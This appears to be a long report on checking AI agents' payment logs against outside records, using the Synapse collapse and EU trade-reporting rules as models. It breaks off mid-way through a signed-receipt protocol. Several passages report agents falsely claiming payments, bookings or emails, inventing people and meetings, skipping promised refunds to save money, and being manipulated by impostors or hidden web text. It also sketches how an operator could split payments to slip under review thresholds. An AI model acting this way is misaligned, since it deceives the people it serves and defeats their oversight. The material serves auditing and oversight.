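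According to the CFPB's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), a court filing by the US consumer finance regulator, Synapse and one of the banks, Evolve, knew by September 2023 at the latest that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. The two companies have publicly blamed each other and never resolved the dispute. Synapse's brokerage subsidiary nevertheless moved about $650 million from Evolve to other banks over several months, and some of that money then moved again.

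Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024. On May 11 Evolve lost access to Synapse's online dashboard and stopped receiving its daily ledger reports. Evolve then froze customers' accounts, and Lineage, another of the banks, did the same.

The court appointed a trustee, Jelena McWilliams, to help return the money. In the banks' first comparison, they held about $180 million, but the ledger showed that customers were owed $265 million, a shortfall of $85 million (McWilliams, 2024, *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee’s Initial Status Report*). Two weeks later the estimated shortfall was $65 million to $96 million (McWilliams, 2024, *Chapter 11 Trustee’s Third Status Report*). The banks also held about $31 million from interest and rebates, and nobody knew how much of it belonged to customers.

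The pooled accounts made it very hard to say whose money was missing. If *xᵢ* is the amount that customer *i* should have and *B* is the cash in a fully funded pool, the bank's balance confirms only one equation:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ = *B*

Thousands of different sets of customer balances can add up to the same total. If the cash falls short of that total, the comparison doesn't show which balances are wrong, or whether they are all correct and someone else has the money. To find out, the banks needed records of the individual deposits, withdrawals and transfers. But for some apps, customers' deposits went to one bank and their withdrawals came from another, so neither bank had records of both. An operator that runs many agents from a single wallet has a smaller version of this problem, because the blockchain shows the wallet's balance but only the operator's log shows how much each agent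 spent.

AMG, another of the banks, reported that nearly all the apps it dealt with had confirmed their customers' balances. This was useful evidence of what customers were owed, but an app's balance doesn't show which bank has the cash. The banks did fully reconcile a much smaller set of demand deposit accounts, and the trustee knew of no shortfall in those accounts.

Synapse had run out of money and dismissed all its employees on May 24, the day the trustee was appointed, so nobody was left to explain the ledger. She couldn't afford to rehire them or pay forensic accountants. One option was to divide the shortfall proportionally among all customers, who would have received about 68 cents on the dollar based on the first figures.

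Customers' payouts depended heavily on which bank supposedly held their money. McWilliams (2025) said in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fifteenth Status Report* that the banks had paid out most of the $219 million they had frozen. AMG had distributed more than 99% of its share and Lineage about 95%, while Evolve declined to give a total for its pooled funds. One customer of the savings app Yotta had a balance of over $11,000, but Evolve told her it owed her about $1.50, according to The Reynolds Center's *The human cost of Synapse's collapse* (2025).

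The trustee, McWilliams, never clearly established the size or source of the shortfall. She blamed the complexity of Synapse's systems, the cost of interpreting the data and some banks' failure to share necessary information. At the start of 2025, Evolve made a similar complaint about the other three banks. In April, McWilliams announced that she had wound down her reconciliation work for lack of money (*Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixteenth Status Report*, 2025). In June, she asked the court to convert the case to a liquidation or dismiss it (PYMNTS, *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*).

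The CFPB sued Synapse in August 2025 for failing to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to make sure those records matched the banks'. The CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* puts the shortfall at $60 million to $90 million. In September the court entered an agreed judgment with a $1 penalty, which let the CFPB compensate customers from a fund that collects penalties from other cases. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* lists $46,248,291 set aside for Synapse customers that November. Customers were still pursuing a proposed class action against an Arkansas bank in May 2026, according to Konieczny's *Consumers Say Bank Can't Escape Fintech Collapse Suit* (2026).

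## What an unpaired or mismatched record shows

A break shows that two records don't match, but not which one is wrong or why. In the month with 200 payments, the unlogged charges included a card fee and a $200 payment by the agent. The overseer usually needs another record to tell such cases apart.

| Where the entry is | Possible cause | Record that would help confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log only | Not yet settled | The issuer's pending charges or the next statement |
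| Log only | Declined | The issuer's authorization records |
| Log only | Invented by the model | The harness's saved tool results and the seller's order list |
| Log only | Paid from an account outside the check | The seller's record of which card or wallet paid |
| Outside record only | Fee or refund | The bank's fee schedule or the seller's refund record |
| Outside record only | A person using the same account | The seller's login and delivery records |
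| Outside record only | Stolen credentials | The device and network address behind the order |
| Outside record only | Logging fault | Error reports and a rerun of the same order |
| Outside record only | Deliberate omission | The change history of the logging code |
| Both, but different | Rounding | The seller's invoice, with unrounded prices |
| Both, but different | Currency conversion | The issuer's exchange rate for that charge |
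| Both, but different | Partial delivery | The seller's shipping record and list of charges |
| Both, but different | False amount | The checkout or invoice that the seller issued |

### Entries found only in the log

Suppose the log contains a $120 toner order that isn't on the card statement, and the issuer has no record of declining it. The overseer can ask the stationer for its order list. If the order is there but was charged to a different card, the agent has been using an account that the overseer didn't know about, and may have bought other things with it.

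If the stationer has no such order, the log entry is probably false, and the harness's saved tool results can help show where the false entry came from. If the tool returned an error but the model reported a successful order, the model's report is false. If the tool result contains an order number that the stationer never issued, the harness may have generated a fake order number, or the agent may have ordered from a website posing as the stationer.

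### Documented false reports by agents

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. An agent booking flights clicked the Pay button and, without loading the next page, reported seeing a message that the payment was complete. When it loaded the page, the payment form was still there. After another click, it reported seeing the reservation details, again without loading them. It then created two Google Calendar events for "confirmed" flights and told the user the booking was complete.

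The harness's log was enough to show that the agent had no basis for these reports, because it contained the pages the agent had loaded. If the airline and card had been real, the airline's booking system and the card issuer could have shown whether any payment went through. The calendar would have been misleading because the agent had written the entries. Although they were stored on Google's servers, they were no more independent than the agent's message to the user.

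Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often AI agents falsely reported success in simulated customer service. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that it had refunded $686, but the database had no refund. Such false reports made up 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false reports, but Advani cautions that one telecom test with 15 false reports can't establish the cause. The rate also ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so these results are a poor guide to how newer models will behave.

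In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small, real store in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account whose details it had made up. The payment history of the shop's real account would have shown that money for those orders wasn't arriving.

The agent also described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, the company that helped run the shop. An Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person worked there. The agent's notes later described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Payment records could not have shown that this entry was false, but the security team could have been asked about it.

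Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by agents. One agent, asked for a safety inspection report that didn't exist, invented the findings and said it had emailed a copy. A mail server's log could show that no email was sent, but not whether the agent was confused or dishonest. The agent's saved reasoning suggests dishonesty: "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." Usually the evidence is less clear. Andon Labs says that most of its agents' false statements were unintentional, and that deception can be hard to distinguish from hallucination and forgetfulness.

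An agent can also make a promise and not keep it. In a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar but never paid, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Comparing the payment log with the bank's records would not reveal this, because neither would contain a refund, so the overseer would need the customer's copy of the promise.

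Refund totals can suggest where to look. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 across six simulated runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. The low figure doesn't by itself show how many refunds Opus 5 owed, but in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

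### Payments missing from the log

The bank usually labels its own fees, and a refund entry normally includes the seller's name. If an employee bought the office chair, the seller's records may show the employee's login, and the employee may still have the receipt. Stolen credentials are more likely if the order came from an unfamiliar device and went to an address the firm has never used.

A logging fault can be hard to distinguish from a deliberate omission. Suppose five payments are missing from an agent's log, all above its $200 limit, although only a tenth of its payments are that large. If a fault dropped entries at random, the chance that all five would be large is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But large payments might go through separate approval code, and a bug in that code could produce the same pattern.

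The overseer can rerun the orders in a test copy of the harness. If the entries disappear again, the cause is in the code, as with the calls that SWE-agent dropped whenever a model sent several at once. Someone may still have written the code deliberately to hide large payments. The change history could show who added that code and when, provided the operator couldn't rewrite the history.

If an entry is missing because a whole log was lost, Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping.

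The British Post Office scandal shows the harm of treating a discrepancy as proof of dishonesty. Its branches used an accounting system called Horizon. Some employees of the technology company Fujitsu knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce losses "illusory rather than real", according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal* says that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that thousands took the blame for losses that didn't exist. An overseer should therefore look for faults in both record systems before accusing an operator.

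### Entries with different amounts

The size of a difference can be a clue to its cause. An amount that is 100 times too large suggests that a program confused dollars with cents. If someone swaps two neighboring digits *a* and *b*, the number changes by a multiple of 9:

(10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9(*a* − *b*)

If the log has $68.40 for an $86.40 order, two digits may have been swapped. Swapping two digits changes an amount by a multiple of 9 cents, and the difference here is 1,800 cents, or 9 × 200. This is weak evidence, because about one in nine unrelated differences is also a multiple of 9.

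In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an agent told a customer that the total fare for a group was $1,197, which was actually the fare per passenger. The total was $3,591. The customer agreed, but the agent never made the booking. If it had, the airline's invoice would have shown three times the price the customer approved. The exact multiple would have suggested that the agent had quoted the fare for one passenger, and the customer's confirmation would have shown that the mistake affected the decision to buy.

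### Linking a payment to an agent

A card record links a payment to an account, but anyone with the card number or password may be able to use the account. In October 2026, US banks found signs of AI agents acting in customers' accounts, according to an Axios report summarized in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026). Many of the agents appeared to have valid customer logins, while others seemed to lack permission. A valid login doesn't show whether the customer, the customer's agent or someone else's agent was using the account.

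A display name is even weaker evidence than an account. Andon Labs' agents could once see only the names of Slack users. People copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. A human check at the last step prevented the orders, but a record of the conversation that showed only display names would have pointed to the wrong person.

Even when an agent clearly made the purchase, a mismatch can have several explanations. Wagner and Mushahwar note that early in a dispute it may be hard to tell whether the customer's agent misread its instructions, a criminal took over that agent, or a criminal's own agent posed as the customer's. A record of which key signed the order could help identify an impostor. To tell the other two cases apart, the overseer would also need the customer's instructions and any other messages the agent received, because both cases involve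 the same agent and perhaps the same key.

Giving each agent separate credentials removes some of this uncertainty. If the office agent has its own card, a chair bought by an employee should not appear on that card's statement. An unlogged charge is then stronger evidence of a problem with the agent, its log or the security of its card. Similarly, in Zhao's email case, the mail gateway could record which client program sent each message. That would distinguish the agent from a person using the same account, but it wouldn't show whether the agent bypassed its log or the log dropped the entry.

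PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* reports that Stripe puts agent purchases on one-time virtual cards. Each card number works for only one purchase, so it can help match the charge to its log entry. But merchants say these cards count as commercial and cost more to accept.

A charge on an agent's own card doesn't prove that the agent made the purchase, because the operator's staff can also use the card if they can read its number. A payment service that keeps the number secret and records which agent requested each charge would give better evidence. The card's records may still be incomplete if the agent can pay in other ways.

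### When most flags are innocent

At scale, most breaks may be innocent even if the program catches every false entry. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 log entries are false and the program flags all 100. If 1% of the other 999,900 entries also break for innocent reasons, the program flags another 9,999. Only 100 of the 10,099 flagged entries, or about 1 in 101, are false.

In general, let *p* be the share of entries that are false, *s* the share of false entries that the program flags, and *f* the share of true entries that it flags. The probability that a flagged entry is false is:

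*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Reviewing all 10,099 flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. A reviewer who found only innocent causes in the first 50 might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the rest had innocent causes too.

Better identifiers reduce *f*. If sellers and the harness share order numbers, the program makes fewer pairing mistakes, and the innocent break rate might fall to 0.1%. Reviewers could also check only large entries. Suppose 50,000 entries are over $500, including 60 of the false ones.

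| Method | False entries flagged | Innocent flags | Share of flags that are false entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original check | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Better identifiers | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Only entries over $500 | 60 | 499 | 11% |
| Both changes | 60 | 50 | 55% |

The size threshold leaves about half as many flags to review as better identifiers do, but it misses 40 false entries. A dishonest operator who knows the threshold could also avoid review by logging a false $9,000 expense as 20 payments of $450. The overseer can respond by applying the threshold to each payee's monthly total, though the operator could then invent more payees.

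Random checks below the threshold make splitting riskier. If the overseer reviews 5% of the small breaks at random, a single false payment has a 5% chance of being reviewed. With 20 false payments, the chance that at least one gets reviewed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

All of these figures depend on false entries showing up as unpaired or mismatched. If the operator has arranged matching sales with a seller it controls, *s* could be close to zero for the entries those sales match.

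Advani's results give real error rates for a different kind of check, a simple program that looks for false success in the text of agents' work:

| Share of interactions flagged | False reports found | Flags that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

These rates look much better than 1 in 101, partly because about 7% of the interactions in the test ended in a false report of success. If only 1 in 10,000 did, and the error rates were those of the 10% setting, about 1 flag in 750 would be correct. The best AI judge found 13% of the false reports at the 10% setting. Advani recommends using the simple program only to choose cases for review, and checking the system's state directly where the stakes are high.

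### What a clean reconciliation leaves open

An agent may have bought something without permission even if every entry has a pair and every amount agrees. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has the order, the payment service has the charge and the agent's provider has the instruction. All three records may be accurate, and the order and charge would match. To find the violation, the overseer has to compare the purchase with the instruction, and nothing in those records links the two.

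ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises shoppers to keep their instructions, spending limits and approvals along with their receipts. According to The Paypers, the dispute company Chargebacks911 recommends that businesses document the authorization when the user delegates the task, rather than reconstruct it after a dispute. Zhao points out that even an approval for the exact purchase can't show what the person who approved it understood.

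An authorized purchase may also be unwise. Anthropic's shop agent bought tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Even if the supplier's invoices and the customers' payments matched the agent's log exactly, the shop would still have lost money on them. To judge the decision, an overseer would need to know what price information the agent could have found at the time.

An illegal deal can still produce matching records. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by an AI agent. In the second phase, the agent and its AI manager were ready to fix a January price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions. If the market price was different in January, one side would have paid the other the difference. An employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. If they had gone ahead, the contract, both parties' books and the bank transfer could all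 have matched.

The records also don't show why the agent acted. It may have followed its user's instruction, made a mistake or obeyed text that an attacker hid on a web page, and the payment would look the same in each case. The messages and pages the agent received can narrow the possibilities. Its stated reasoning may also help, but it comes from the model whose conduct is in question, so the overseer can't assume it gives the real cause.

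## How two-sided trade reporting works at scale

Since February 2014, EU law has required both parties to a derivatives trade to report it separately. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. The EU passed this law, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), after the 2008 financial crisis so that regulators could see who owed what to whom. The reports go to trade repositories, companies that store them, compare the two sides and pass the data to regulators. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), repositories received an average of 53 million new or updated records a day in 2025.

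### One swap, two reports

Suppose a bank and an insurance company agree on a five-year interest rate swap by phone on Tuesday, March 3. The insurer will pay the bank 2.5% a year on €10 million, and the bank will pay the insurer a rate that changes every six months. No money moves that day, so neither firm's bank statement would show the trade.

Each firm already has a legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code from a global register. The trade also needs a unique transaction identifier (UTI), which both reports must contain. EU rules set out who creates it. If a clearing house, trading venue or electronic confirmation platform handled the trade, it generally does. In a direct trade between a financial firm and a non-financial one, the financial firm does. Two financial firms trading directly must agree on who does, and if they can't, a tie-break based on their LEIs decides.

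Suppose the bank takes on the job. The rest goes as follows:

1. The bank sends the UTI to the insurer by 10:00 UTC on Wednesday.
2. By the end of Wednesday, each firm sends its own report to a repository. They may use different repositories, which then have to exchange data.
3. The repository rejects any report that breaks the format rules.
4. It pairs the two reports by looking for the same UTI with the parties reversed: (bank, insurer, UTI) and (insurer, bank, UTI).
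5. It matches the other fields, such as the amount, the fixed rate and the end date.
6. It sends the results to both firms, so they can correct any breaks, and to the regulators.

Some fields in the two firms' reports should match, while others should be opposites. For example, if both firms report that they pay the fixed rate, one of them is wrong. A-Team Insight's *EMIR and MiFID Transaction Reporting Challenges Continue to Trouble Firms and Regulators* explains that fields such as the time of the trade need only agree within a set range, and says that 47 fields were compared in 2019.

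Pairing uses only the three identifiers, with no fallback to amounts and dates. If the insurer mistypes one character of the UTI, both reports stay unpaired even if everything else in them matches. The firms must also report later changes to the swap, including its end. If they cancel it after two years and only the bank reports this, the insurer's report stays open and has nothing to pair with.

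### Pairing and matching rates

The published results look like a single series, but they come from different calculations.

| Date | Result | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | 86% paired, 40% matched | Average reconciliation rates that ESMA disclosed |
| Around the start of 2021 | 53% paired | ESMA's own pairing of open derivatives |
| End of 2021 | About 60% paired | The same, after UK firms had left the system |
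| May 2024 | About 64% paired | Individual trades, just after a revision of the rules |
| End of 2024 | Nearly 80% paired | Individual trades |
| End of 2025 | About 88% to 90% paired | Open derivatives that both sides must report |

Risk.net obtained the 2019 figures through a freedom of information request and published them in *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. The matching rate sounds dreadful, but a trade matches only if every compared field agrees. If each of 47 fields agreed in 98% of trades, and errors in different fields were independent, the share of trades that matched would be:

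0.98⁴⁷ ≈ 39%

Real errors probably cluster in the same trades, so the average agreement per field may have been lower than 98%. The 40% could also be too favorable because, as A-Team Insight points out, it may include trades where one party filed both reports, which ought to match perfectly.

The drop from 86% to 53% probably reflects a change of method. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) bases the later figure on a simulation of the repositories' pairing, run on all open derivatives except those with a party outside the European Economic Area. By that measure, pairing rose from about 40% to 53% during 2020. About 20 million open derivatives were still unpaired, which ESMA considered very poor for a test that requires only three fields to match. The rate for the end of 2021 comes from ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2021* (2022).

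A major revision called EMIR REFIT took effect in April 2024 and put all reports into a common format. According to ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025), repositories rejected about 20% of submissions at first, and about 12 million open derivatives, or 36% of the total, still had to be converted to the new format. By February 2025, the rejection rate had fallen to between 1% and 2.5%, and only 2% of the derivatives still needed converting. Some of the improvement in pairing may therefore come from firms finishing the switch, though pairing kept improving through 2025. Finberg (2025) gives the pairing rates for that year.

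For the period since the revision, ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR* (2025) defines three useful measures. All three are divided by the number of open derivatives that both parties must report, although the measure of one-sided trades leaves out positions, which are net totals of many trades:

- **One-sided trades:** only one party has reported the trade.
- **Unpaired reports:** the repository hasn't found the other side's report.
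- **Unmatched reports:** the repository hasn't been able to reconcile the fields.

ESMA says the rates of one-sided trades and unpaired reports both fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to between 10% and 12% by the end of 2025. It also monitors unmatched derivatives but didn't publish that rate, so there is no recent figure to compare with the 40% from 2019.

ESMA's presentations sometimes describe the measure of one-sided trades as the difference between the numbers of trades that two parties report. This is a weaker test because the totals can match even when the trades don't. If the bank reports trades 1 to 10 with the insurer and the insurer reports trades 3 to 12, each has reported ten trades and the difference is zero, but trades 1, 2, 11 and 12 each have only one report.

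### Securities financing

A similar law, the Securities Financing Transactions Regulation (SFTR), covers loans of securities and loans backed by them. Firms began reporting these in July 2020. Finberg reports that 35% of trades were unpaired at the end of 2024, down from 40% in mid-2023. At about the same time, according to ESMA, 34% of trades lacked one side's report, compared with 10% of positions. By late 2025, the unpaired share had fallen to about 28%.

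Matching is much worse, with loan details failing to match in between 50% and 64% of reports in 2024 and 2025. The mismatch rate for collateral, the assets that secure the loan, was mostly between 70% and 78% and fell to about 65% by late 2025. ESMA attributes this partly to collateral changing during a loan. If a borrower swaps one bond for another in the afternoon and only the lender updates its report that day, the two reports disagree even though both firms know about the swap.

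An agent's subscription or running account with a seller would have the same difficulty, because both sides would have to update their records at the same time. A single purchase of paper is easier to match, since its details are mostly fixed once the stationer ships it.

### Why reports don't pair or match

Sometimes one party simply doesn't report. ESMA's other explanations involve two parties that both report but disagree about how:

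- They use different trade identifiers, or one of them misidentifies the other.
- One reports individual trades and the other reports a position.
- They apply different national definitions of a derivative, so only one believes it has to report.
- One reports more than the law requires.
- One doesn't report that a trade has ended.

When one party reports individual trades and the other reports a combined position, their counts can differ enormously. In ESMA's example, one party reports 1,000 derivatives and its counterparty reports only one, which could happen if the counterparty had combined all 1,000 trades into a position. An agent's log of 1,000 price lookups would disagree in the same way with a payment company's record of one batch.

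Even large, expert institutions have these problems. ESMA found that clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it, often report inconsistently, as do their member firms. Other firms rely on them for trade identifiers and valuations, so a mistake can spread to many reports. A single firm can also distort the totals. In 2021, one firm's missing end dates caused the number of open securities financing trades to keep growing until its regulator stepped in and the firm corrected the dates that November.

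When ESMA compared the repositories' statistics for the second half of 2021, it found that two repositories could report different numbers for the trades they had matched with each other. One possible reason is that they submitted data for comparison at different times of day.

Regulators may have to contact both parties to find out which one caused a break. In a recent exercise, ESMA asked 18 national regulators to follow up on 228 reporting problems at 86 firms. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of the 228 cases. ESMA attributes most of the improvement to the follow-up. That seems plausible, but there was no comparison group, and reporting was improving across the market in the same period.

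### What regulators lost when UK firms stopped reporting

Brexit happened to show the value of the second report. At the end of 2020, ESMA could see about 3.5 million open derivatives that one party had reported and the other had not, though it apparently should have. These were about 5% of the derivatives it could check. After UK firms left the EU system, ESMA could see only about 0.5 million, or 1%.

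ESMA attributes the drop in missing reports to the end of UK reporting, which it says made them harder to detect. EU firms had not become more careful. Suppose a French bank failed to report a swap with a London bank. Before Brexit, the London bank's report would have exposed the omission. Afterward, EU repositories received no report from either bank, so the swap disappeared from the statistics.

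A low break rate can therefore mean that the records agree or that fewer outside records are available. If unexplained breaks in an office agent's log fell from 5% in March to 1% in April, the overseer should check that the same sellers and banks supplied records in both months before concluding that the log had improved.

### The cost argument

Firms have complained for years about the cost of reporting every trade twice. In ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (July 2, 2026), they name reconciliation as the main cost of two-sided reporting. They need staff and software to compare reports, investigate mismatches, contact the other party and send corrections. For non-financial companies, such as an airline that uses derivatives to fix its fuel costs, two-sided reporting is the largest reporting cost.

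Critics also doubt that two-sided reporting helps regulators much. A consultancy's study for ESMA concluded that the extra work doesn't bring comparable supervisory value where the two reports largely duplicate each other. Risk.net said the 2019 matching rate put the value of two-sided reporting in question. If most trades don't match, a regulator can't investigate every mismatch, and most of the mismatches may be trivial.

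The argument for two reports is that a regulator with only one has nothing independent to compare it with. ESMA says the second report lets regulators check consistency, notice missing trades and follow risk as it passes from one firm to another. The Brexit figures are good evidence that a second report helps regulators notice missing trades.

As a compromise, ESMA proposes that financial firms report for both sides in all their trades with non-financial companies, and be legally liable for the reports. This is already the rule when they trade privately with smaller non-financial companies. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of the parties that must report but account for less than 10% of reported trades, so the change would relieve many companies of reporting while affecting few trades. The non-financial company would still have to supply any details that the financial firm couldn't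 be expected to know, and make sure they were correct.

ESMA rejected a complete move to single-sided reporting because regulators would lose independent data points. It left open how two financial firms, or two non-financial ones, should divide the reporting. Later rules could assign it to the "most sophisticated" party or have both parties keep reporting some or all of the data.

For the trades it covers, however, the proposal would remove the independence that ESMA wants to protect. If the bank writes both reports, they will agree even when the bank is wrong, and ESMA would drop the repository's comparison for these trades. ESMA accepts that the bank's internal controls would matter more. A separate rule would still require the two parties to compare their portfolios of privately traded derivatives directly, so the airline could find a false entry, though the regulator wouldn't receive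 a second report. The loss seems tolerable because the change affects less than a tenth of trades, but a rise in the pairing rate afterward would be little evidence of better accuracy.

Comparing fewer fields might save money while losing less evidence. Regulators need only the three identifiers to notice that one party hasn't reported, and many of the breaks that firms investigate come from the other fields. As a small step in this direction, ESMA plans to be more lenient about the name of the index underlying a derivative, which firms enter as free text. If one firm wrote "6-month Euribor" and the other "EURIBOR 6M", a program would report a break even though both entries were correct.

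Nobody has published a good estimate of what two-sided reporting alone costs. ESMA estimates that reporting under EMIR, SFTR and a third law, MiFIR, costs roughly €1.0 billion to €4.2 billion a year. The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey in three different ways. In the long run, it wants to combine reporting under the three laws into one system in which firms report each transaction once. ESMA (2026) expects this to save €250 million to €1 billion a year, but part of the savings would come from removing overlaps between the laws.

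### How firms check their reports under MiFIR

The Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) requires investment firms to report their trades in shares, bonds and some derivatives to a national regulator, mainly so that it can detect market abuse. Firms must also regularly compare their own trading records with samples of the data the regulator holds.

Suppose a firm sells 500 shares and its reporting software adds a zero. The regulator's copy shows 5,000 and the firm's trading record shows 500, so the firm can find the mistake without contacting the buyer. But if the trader never entered the sale, it will be missing from both records. The records will also match if the trader entered a false sale and the software reported it correctly.

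This is like comparing an agent log with a copy that the harness sent to someone else, and it has the same blind spots. It is easier to run than two-sided reporting because the firm doesn't need to agree on anything with its counterparties.

Reporting errors can last for years when firms have to find their own. In March 2019, the UK's financial regulator fined Goldman Sachs over £34 million for more than 220 million reporting errors, and UBS over £27 million for more than 135 million. Both sets of errors occurred under an earlier version of the rules and, according to A-Team Insight, stretched over nine and a half years.

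Regulators don't rely entirely on firms' own checks. Two investment firms that trade with each other may both have to report, and ESMA began comparing such reports systematically in 2025. The main problems were in three fields:

- **Transaction code:** one firm's software removed the zeros at the start of the code, so it no longer matched the other firm's.
- **Time:** the test allowed a difference of one second. Differences of up to seven seconds suggested network delays, while differences of about an hour suggested that a clock was wrong.
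- **Quantity:** mismatches were concentrated in two countries, which may mean that local reporting practices caused them.

None of these patterns suggests fraud, and an overseer of AI agents could expect similar ones. For example, software that treats order number 004471 as a number instead of text will turn it into 4471, which won't match the seller's record.

### What carries over to agents

The most useful lesson from EMIR is to settle in advance who creates the shared identifier, when the other party must receive it and what happens if the two sides disagree. For the paper order, the stationer could create an order number at checkout, and the harness could save it before paying. Both sides should also decide whether one record covers a single purchase or a batch.

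Comparing fewer fields would also help. Still assuming 98% agreement per field, all five fields would agree in about 90% of purchases, compared with 39% for all 47. The amount, currency, date, seller and quantity would be enough for most office supplies. To identify the item, a product code is better than a description, because "copy paper, white" and "A4 80 g ream" may describe the same product.

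Other parts of the system would be much harder to copy. Derivatives traders must report by law, but the stationer has no duty to send its order list to anyone who oversees the firm's agent. The threat of punishment may not explain much of EMIR's progress, since national regulators took only two formal measures over EMIR reporting in 2024, with fines totalling €90,000. Regular contact with regulators probably did more, and most agents' counterparties have no such contact either.

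EMIR also deals with parties that can be identified. An LEI identifies a registered legal entity, whereas an operator can create a new wallet for an agent in seconds. Even LEIs don't prove that two parties are independent.

Standard contracts also make matching easier. Traders describe swaps with common fields and product codes, whereas agents may buy paper, a flight, a database search or an hour of computing time, each with different terms. A swap can also stay open for years, which gives the parties time and a reason to correct their reports, but few sellers would bother to correct the record of a one-cent purchase.

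Most firms that report under EMIR are regulated and presumably trying to comply, yet after nearly 12 years of reporting, at least 10% of reports were unpaired. If checks on agent logs produced that many innocent breaks, a few false entries would be hard to find.

The cost matters most for small payments. Firms filed about 23.8 billion records under EMIR, SFTR and MiFIR in 2025, based on ESMA's totals. Dividing the estimated annual cost of reporting by that number gives roughly 4 to 18 cents per record. This is a crude average that covers much more than reconciliation, and a simpler system for agents could be far cheaper. At that price, a record of the $86.40 paper order would be affordable, but a record of a price lookup that costs a tenth of a cent would cost at least 40 times as much as the lookup.

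## Shared identifiers and receipts signed by the receiving service

The two sides of a swap are legally required to use the same identifier, but an agent and the stationer it buys from are not. Researchers and developers have proposed two ways to make such records comparable. One is to add a common reference to the records that companies already keep. The other is to have the service that the agent calls sign a new record of the call.

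### A reference for each task

In the earlier example of the unwanted shirt, nothing linked the order and the charge to the user's instruction. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, suggests a task reference, a random label that belongs to one job and appears in every participating company's records. For the paper order, it might work like this:

1. The agent's provider turns the user's request into limits that a program can check, such as "paper only, up to $100, today". The user approves them.
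2. The provider signs an authorization record that contains the user's account, the agent, the limits and the task reference.
3. The agent sends this record to the stationer, which checks the signature and compares the order with the limits.
4. The stationer stores the reference with its decision, and the payment service stores it with the charge. The provider keeps the user's original words.

An overseer could then search all three companies' records for the same label. A refused order would also leave a record. The overseer could compare the user's words with the approved limits to see whether the provider had mistranslated the request.

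The agent's permission to act comes from the signed record, not the reference. Every company in the chain can read the reference, so if it granted permission, any of them could place orders in the user's name. The signed record also grants narrower permission than an ordinary access token. A user may have given an app a token to shop at a store weeks ago. As Luitel points out, that token still works on a day when the user only wants the agent to look.

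Even a random identifier can help companies combine what they know about a user, so Luitel would make it short-lived and visible only to the companies working on the task. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a similar identifier and warn that it can reveal a job's rough size and who took part earlier. Among other remedies, they suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. This would suit an overseer, who needs to match the records even though the companies don't.

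A task reference makes records easier to match but doesn't make any of them more independent. The seller copies the reference from the agent's request, much as a bank copies a payer's reference. An operator that is also the agent's provider could sign a false version of what the user asked for. Task references also don't help anyone find purchases the agent makes without sending one, which it can do unless sellers refuse such orders.

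These references have no common standard yet. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes signed tokens that carry identity and context from one service to the next, but only within a single trusted domain, such as one company's systems. The IETF, which develops internet standards, declined a request for a session on agent audit trails in July 2026, according to the history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). A US Senate bill introduced that month, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require evidence linking different companies' records.

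### How Sello works

Figuera's proposal for receipts from the receiving service includes a working protocol named Sello. It is meant to protect an agent's owner, who deploys the agent, from a dishonest operator or a compromised agent. The owner has a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. The paper order would go as follows:

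1. A token issuer puts the owner's public key in the agent's access token and signs the token.
2. The agent presents the token to the stationer, which checks the issuer's signature and reads the owner's key.
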